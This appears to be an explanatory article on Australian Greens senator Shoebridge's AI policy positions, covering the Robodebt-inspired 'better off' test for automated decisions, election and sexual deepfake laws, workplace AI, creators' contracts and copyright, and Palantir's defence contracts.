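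Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims unemployment payments for the second half. In those 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income. Robodebt spread annual income evenly across the year, so its software would count A$1,000 of income in each of the 26 fortnights and raise a debt. Under the Greens' test, the software could not raise the debt on its own, because the debt would leave her worse off. An officer would have to step in, and could check her payslips. If the software instead found that the department had underpaid her by A$40 a fortnight, it could pay her the arrears immediately.

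A harder case arises if the woman takes casual work and reports A$600 for a fortnight. Her payment falls according to a formula in the law, which software can apply without error. Because she is worse off, on a literal reading an officer must handle the change, which takes time and doesn't benefit her. The Greens could avoid this result by comparing the automated decision with the one an officer would have made, but they did not specify the comparison. Nor did they say whether each person must be better off, or only the affected people as a group. If only the group must be better off, a system that paid most claimants faster could pass the test even if it wrongly cut off a few.

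European data protection law instead gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if that decision is legally binding or significantly affects them. Canada requires human review for certain high-risk government uses. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, another chapter of the committee's report, describes both. These rules depend on how much is at stake, which an agency can judge before it builds a system, whereas the Greens' test depends on the result, so software would have to identify unfavourable decisions and pass them to an officer. That is workable and puts a human check where Robodebt needed one, but it would do little good if the officer simply approved whatever appeared on the screen. Peter Leonard, a witness from the Law Council of Australia, told the inquiry that the people checking automated decisions need the skills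 to judge how reliable the system is.

The majority wanted people to have a right to request meaningful information about how a substantially automated decision was made, but it did not adopt a "better off" test. It also endorsed the royal commission's call for a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department told the committee that it had not comprehensively audited how much federal agencies used such systems, which made any rule harder to design.

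In its April 2026 reply, the Australian Government addressed the Greens' recommendation together with the majority's, but neither accepted nor rejected the test. It said it was still developing the framework, which would cover government services whether or not they used AI and would include safeguards and transparency requirements. It was also considering the right to an explanation.

From 10 December 2026, the 2024 privacy amendments will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and what kinds of personal information they use to do it. The woman with the false debt could then find out that the department automates debt assessments using tax records, but not how it calculated her debt. She would have to read the policy to find this out, and the committee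 cited a study estimating that an Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter.

### A ban on election deepfakes

Shoebridge made his most precise proposal on AI in October 2024, when the committee published its interim report on elections. He wanted a temporary ban on unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates. The ban would start with the issue of the writs, which formally begin an election, and end the day after the vote. Parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings would be exempt, and the law would lapse when the new parliament began.

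The majority preferred to wait, recommending voluntary codes for labelling AI content before the 2025 election and a review of tougher measures in time for the following one. The Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, welcomed a review but refused to support "any rushed legislative response", especially one that restricted speech. The Greens' exemptions and short time limit partly address the concern about speech. They also make the ban easier to defend in court, since the High Court has found that the constitution implies a freedom of political communication.

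A more serious problem is that the word "unauthorised" in the Australian Greens' proposal is ambiguous. The party complained that a deepfake of the prime minister would be legal as long as it was "properly authorised under the Electoral Act", which means carrying a notice of who is responsible for it. If "unauthorised" had the corresponding meaning in their own proposal, the ban would not have covered that deepfake. The proposal makes sense only if the word means without the candidate's permission, and a bill would have had to say so. The proposal also covered only video, leaving out fake audio, which is often cheaper to make and harder to check.

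Shoebridge warned that without specific laws, AI-manipulated content "will be used to mislead voters or damage candidates' reputations" and would undermine the integrity of the democratic process. Australia voted in May 2025 without the ban. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of federal agencies, then assessed that AI had not interfered with the running of the election and was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the results. This is evidence against his warning about the integrity of the election. But the finding, as the government reported it, concerned the election as a whole, so deepfakes may still have misled some voters or hurt individual candidates.

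Labor's own bill, the Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024, would have prohibited inaccurate and misleading electoral communications and required a notice on material modified with digital technology, including AI. It was broader than the Greens' ban because it was permanent and not limited to videos of candidates, but it would also have required someone to judge what was misleading, which the Coalition strongly opposed. The bill lapsed at the end of that parliament. In April 2026 the government said it would consider changes to electoral law after a parliamentary committee finished its inquiry into the 2025 election.

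### Sexual deepfakes and "nudify" apps

Parliament acted faster on sexual deepfakes. In August 2024 it amended the Criminal Code to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers material created or altered with AI. Sharing such material of an adult carries up to six years in prison, or up to seven if the person who shares it also made it. The federal offence does not cover someone who makes an image but does not share it.

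The government has also promised to restrict access, through app stores and search engines, to "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. This could stop some people before they make an image, but anyone who already has the software, or gets it elsewhere, could still use it.

The Greens' additional comments on the committee's 2024 reports do not mention sexual deepfakes, and Shoebridge's election ban would have covered them only if they were videos of candidates. His objections to the 2026 privacy draft are more relevant. Under the draft, a victim could ask a large platform to erase a fake image, but would have no such right against a small nudify app below the threshold that he wants removed. The person who made the image could also keep it, just as the wearer of smart glasses can keep a recording, because the Privacy Act does not bind private individuals.

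## What does he want for workers and artists, and what does he say about military AI?

The government's privacy draft keeps the exemption for employee records, so it would do little about the data that employers' software collects on their staff. Shoebridge has called more than once for laws to protect workers from AI, but the detailed proposals came from the 2024 committee's majority and from his party's election platform.

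### AI that affects people's rights at work

The majority's fifth recommendation was that any legal definition of high-risk AI should clearly include "the use of AI that impacts on the rights of people at work". Suppose a warehouse uses software that sets each worker's hourly target and recommends dismissing those who keep missing it. A worker who loses her job this way can usually challenge the dismissal only afterwards. The AI Act the majority wanted would require someone, before anyone lost a job, to test the software, tell staff how it worked and make sure a person could overrule it.

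McGrath and Reynolds opposed this recommendation outright, arguing that not every use of AI by "people at work" was high-risk, and that the extra red tape would reduce productivity or weaken the rules for uses that were. But the majority had not proposed to cover every use. An accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email affects nobody's rights. The objection is stronger in borderline cases. Rostering software affects people's hours and therefore their pay, but a small business might not know whether its tool affected anyone's "rights".

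The two sides also disagreed about what counts as harm. The Coalition senators rejected one submitter's view that monitoring keystrokes and emails was "dehumanising, invasive and incompatible with fundamental rights". They supported the majority's sixth recommendation, to apply work health and safety law to AI, but only for what they considered legitimate threats to health and safety. They also supported the seventh, which asked the government to consult workers and employers about further rules. They added that businesses already following the law should not have to consult their employees about how they use AI.

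In its April 2026 reply, the Australian Government did not commit to treating workplace AI as high-risk. It pointed to several reviews, including a parliamentary inquiry into the National Employment Standards (the legal minimum for conditions such as hours and leave) and a review of the model work health and safety laws. It also promised more talks between government, business and unions. Any of these could lead to new rules, but none would require an employer to test a system before using it on staff.

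### The Greens' proposed workplace division

At the 2025 election the Greens proposed an AI Workplace Change Division with its own commissioner. According to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *AI in workplaces* (2025), it would have sat within "Fair Work Australia", the former name of the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The office estimated that the division, with the commissioner and a team of six, would cost about A$2.1 million a year from 1 July 2026, for a total of A$6.4 million to 2028–29 and A$22.5 million by 2035–36 before interest. It did not assess whether that would be enough for the division to do its job.

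The costing also does not describe the job. The name and location suggest that it involved disputes over technological change. Australian industry awards, which set minimum pay and conditions for most occupations, already require employers to consult staff about major technological changes likely to affect them significantly, and the tribunal can deal with disputes about whether they did so. A specialist commissioner could have handled those cases and developed some expertise in how employers use AI. If that was the plan, the division would have helped enforce existing duties but could not have stopped an employer from replacing people with software.

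Seven people could probably handle a modest number of disputes and publish guidance, but they could not inspect workplaces across the country or check hiring software before employers used it, which is closer to what the majority's fifth recommendation implied.

Shoebridge's own statements on work are much less specific than this. In August 2025, according to the Australian Greens, he said that the Productivity Commission's resistance to new AI rules "flies in the face of unions and creatives fighting for workers' rights". In July 2026 he asked for "legislated protections for kids, workers and creators". He doesn't mention the workplace division in either statement, or say whether workers should have a right to be consulted, to refuse monitoring or to have a person review a decision.

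When Shoebridge became leader, he talked much more about work than about AI. In The Queenslander's *New Greens leader ‘angry’ on behalf of everyday workers* (2026), he said he was angry on behalf of people who work 60 hours a week in retail, pay their tax and still can't afford the rent. He blamed the tax system, under which more than a quarter of Australia's biggest corporations pay no corporate tax. More than 1,000 companies paid none in 2025, including technology giants. His plan to tax corporate wealth would therefore apply to some AI companies, but it would not change how employers use their products.

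### Is AI already costing Australians their jobs?

The government's April 2026 reply relied on a 2025 study by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency that analyses the labour market. The study found that AI was more likely to change most jobs than to replace them, and that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation. That is still more than half a million people. The agency saw no large-scale displacement of workers at the time and did not expect the biggest effects on employment for at least a decade.

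The forecast is less reliable than it looks because the agency based its analysis on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By the time the government cited the study, the model was three years old and far more capable ones were in everyday use. An analysis based on a newer model might well put more occupations in the highly exposed group. The government acknowledged that AI's direct effects on the labour market were uncertain.

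Unions say job losses from AI have already begun. On 10 November 2026, the day Albanese announced his regulator for frontier AI, Qantas said that a deal with the consulting firm Accenture would affect about 850 corporate jobs. In *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the ACTU, the national federation of trade unions, linked the cuts to the airline's growing use of AI and said they followed sackings at the banks NAB and ANZ and the design software company Canva. The Greens also criticised the airline, according to the Communist Party of Australia's *Greens slam Qantas job cuts* (2026).

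Qantas is a poor test of the forecast. Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026) reports that Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work, with automation and AI changing it further "over time". The affected jobs are about 3 per cent of the group's Australian workforce, and the first changes are due by mid-2027. If Accenture later automates the work, many of the jobs that AI replaces will be in India. Qantas also had ordinary reasons to cut costs, since its annual profit had fallen by almost 20 per cent and fuel had become more expensive.

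Qantas chief executive Vanessa Hudson blamed the cuts on the "unprecedented" pace of AI, but the Australian Services Union accused the company of using AI as an excuse to move jobs to India, according to The New Daily's *Union slams ‘chilling’ Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). The union's complaint makes the cuts weaker evidence of automation. If AI is only an excuse, the remedy is in the rules on redundancy and offshoring, and an AI Act would have done little for these 850 people.

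The case for workplace protections does not depend on mass unemployment, however. The warehouse worker with the hourly target needs protection even if the total number of jobs never falls. The ACTU also argued that some big companies use AI to intensify work and make jobs worse. McNamara (2026) reports in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout* that the Australian Services Union, in a submission to the joint select committee on AI, asked employers to be more open about the changes they expect AI to bring. This would help staff whether their jobs were being automated or moved overseas.

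The unions and the Greens want similar things but reacted differently to the November plan. The ACTU congratulated the prime minister on "decisive action" the same day the Greens condemned the plan as a capitulation. Many of the ACTU's member unions are affiliated with the Labor Party, which may partly explain why it welcomed the plan so warmly. The planned standards would not cover most of the employers the ACTU was complaining about.

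### Old contracts and cloned voices

The Greens' most distinctive proposal for artists concerns contracts. In their 2024 additional comments, they said the majority had dealt with copyright but missed a problem that many witnesses raised. Companies were interpreting old contracts, many from before generative AI, as permission to train models on creative work or copy a performer's voice or likeness.

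Suppose an actor recorded an audiobook in 2019 under a contract that lets the publisher use the recordings for any purpose and in any medium, including those not yet invented. At the time, both sides would have been thinking of the audiobook and perhaps a few excerpts for advertising. In 2026 the publisher puts the 12 hours of recordings into a voice-cloning tool and has the clone narrate its next 50 titles. The actor is paid nothing for these books and loses the chance to narrate them.

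Copyright protects the recording, which the publisher already has permission to use, but not the sound of her voice. She could argue that the contract never covered cloning, but she would probably have to sue a company that might otherwise hire her again.

The Greens' second recommendation was for "regulatory guidance" to ensure that companies do not unfairly use contracts to acquire a person's likeness, personal attributes or creative works for AI. The recommendation describes the problem well, but the remedy is mild because guidance cannot change a contract. Guidance could still influence how courts and companies apply existing consumer law, which lets courts strike out unfair terms in standard-form contracts with small businesses, which can include self-employed performers. Under a stronger rule, a contract would permit voice cloning only if it said so explicitly, but the Greens did not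 ask for one.

The government listed this recommendation in the workers and copyright parts of its April 2026 reply, but did not mention contracts in either. Instead, it said it was consulting a group of creative, media and technology representatives on licensing copyright material for AI, the copyright status of AI-generated material, and cheaper ways to enforce copyright, possibly through a small claims forum.

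None of these would solve the actor's problem. More licensing could make it worse, because AI developers would pay the rights holder for a licence, and in this example that is the publisher. The government also said its consultations on the next National Cultural Policy would consider how AI affects the creative sector, so contracts may come up there.

### The text and data mining exception

Training a model normally involves copying the works in its training data. Under Australian law, copying a substantial part of a protected work requires permission unless an exception applies. The existing exceptions cover purposes such as study, criticism and news reporting. A text and data mining exception would let AI developers copy works for training without permission. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions of this kind, while the European Union's lets rights holders opt out of commercial mining.

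The Productivity Commission raised the possibility of an Australian exception in its interim report of August 2025. Supporters argue that developers will train on the same works overseas anyway, so strict rules at home mostly drive away investment and hold back smaller Australian developers who can't afford to negotiate thousands of licences. Creators object that an exception would take away their main source of bargaining power and let companies use their work to build competing products.

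Shoebridge replied that the commission's hands-off approach would "green light AI systems to continue to rip off creators". He did not name the exception or discuss the arguments for it, though he clearly opposes unpaid use of creators' work.

The other parties on the 2024 committee had also criticised the technology companies. In three recommendations on the creative industries, the majority referred to the "unprecedented theft" of creative work. It called for more consultation, for developers to disclose and pay for the copyrighted works they train on, and for a way to pay creators when companies sell AI output based on their work. The Copyright Agency (2024) welcomed these recommendations. It collects licence fees for writers, artists and publishers, so it would benefit from a larger licensing market.

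Google, Amazon and Meta had argued that training on Australian content helps AI represent Australian culture. The committee called this argument "farcical". When asked why Google would not be open about its training data, Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, cited the need to protect intellectual property that helps the industry compete. The committee thought it hypocritical for Google to protect its own intellectual property while keeping quiet about its use of other people's. McGrath and Reynolds told the companies to be upfront about what they had used, and supported further consultation on payment for creators.

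The government ruled out the exception in October 2025 and confirmed this in its April 2026 reply. This was a clear win for creators and for Shoebridge's position, although he was one of many critics.

Refusing an exception may also matter less than it seems. Australian copyright law generally covers copying done in Australia, and companies have trained most of the leading models elsewhere. In 2024 the Copyright Agency considered the existing law adequate for AI work done in Australia, but wanted a new law to compensate Australians whose works had trained models overseas, if companies then sold products based on those models in Australia. Refusing an exception does not help a novelist whose books an American company has already copied in the United States, but it would help her if companies began to train large models in Australian data centres, because they would then need licences.

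Creators have been watching the government's dealings with AI companies closely. When the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' communications spokesperson, demanded to see the details. In the Australian Greens' *Government must not sell out Australian artists and environment* (2026), she said big AI companies were lobbying to have copyright protections removed, and that artists feared the deal was a sign that the government was weakening. Hanson-Young, not Shoebridge, has made most of the party's detailed comments on copyright. In July she called the mining of Australian culture and intellectual property "theft", in the same release in which Shoebridge asked for protections for creators.

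That month Albanese promised that his Australian Standards for AI would protect creatives, according to Gupta's *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (2026). *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (SBS News, 2026) also listed copyright among the concerns the plan would address. The standards are not yet law, so in late 2026 developers still have no special exception, and creators still lack the disclosure rules and payment scheme that the committee wanted.

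### Palantir and military AI

Shoebridge has said much less about military AI, even though he became his party's defence spokesperson in 2022 and campaigns against AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In his main statements on AI policy in August 2025 and July 2026, he did not mention autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. He also did not mention AUKUS Pillar II, the part of the pact that covers shared advanced technology, including military AI. He does not appear to have set out a detailed position on either.

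His clearest objection is to Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses data for armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. In July 2026 he complained that Albanese was leaving it "embedded in the agencies holding Australians' most sensitive information including Defence", according to the Australian Greens. He objected on grounds of sovereignty and security, and did not discuss how the software might be used in combat.

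The Australian Greens' campaign *Cancel Palantir's Contracts* does discuss combat. It links the company's AI to lethal targeting in Gaza and says armed forces have used its products for strikes in Iran and Lebanon. It puts Australian defence spending on Palantir at more than A$26 million since 2013. The party wants a freeze on new contracts, a public audit of existing ones and the cancellation of all existing ones. The audit would therefore not affect whether the contracts survived, but it could show what the company had been doing.

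The Defence Department had already disputed the claim that Palantir was embedded. At a June 2026 Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials about spending, Major General Richard Vagg said the company's field staff helped set up its systems but were "in no way embedded" in the units using them. iTnews' *Defence says Palantir is "sandboxed" in its environment* reports that the department was trialling Maven, a Palantir system that combines data to help commanders choose targets. Vagg said Maven ran in a closed environment that was not connected to Defence networks, and that its AI functions were switched off.

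If that is accurate, "embedded" overstates Palantir's role in the Maven trial. But Vagg was speaking only for Defence, and the Greens say Palantir also works inside the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects foreign electronic intelligence, and AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency.

Defence had two active contracts with Palantir at the time. Defence Connect's *Palantir secures $7.6m Defence contract to supply ICT system platform* describes a one-year contract, announced in February 2026, that the department awarded by limited tender, without open competition. iTnews reported a contract signed that month as worth A$10.4 million and running until February 2027. This may be the same contract with a later change in value.

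Capital Brief's *Peter Thiel's Palantir taps Australian lobbyist amid Greens backlash* reports that Palantir appointed the lobbying firm CMAX Advisory a month after the Greens called for a freeze on its government contracts. A former chief of staff to a Labor defence minister founded the firm, which also represents other defence companies. The timing suggests that Palantir took the Greens' campaign seriously, though it may have had other reasons to want a lobbyist.

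Vagg's assurances apply to the trial, but not necessarily to what follows. He said Defence was using Maven to work out what it needs from a permanent system, which would connect to the network of sensors and intelligence systems Defence is building for targeting. He did not say whether Palantir would supply that system or whether its AI functions would stay off.
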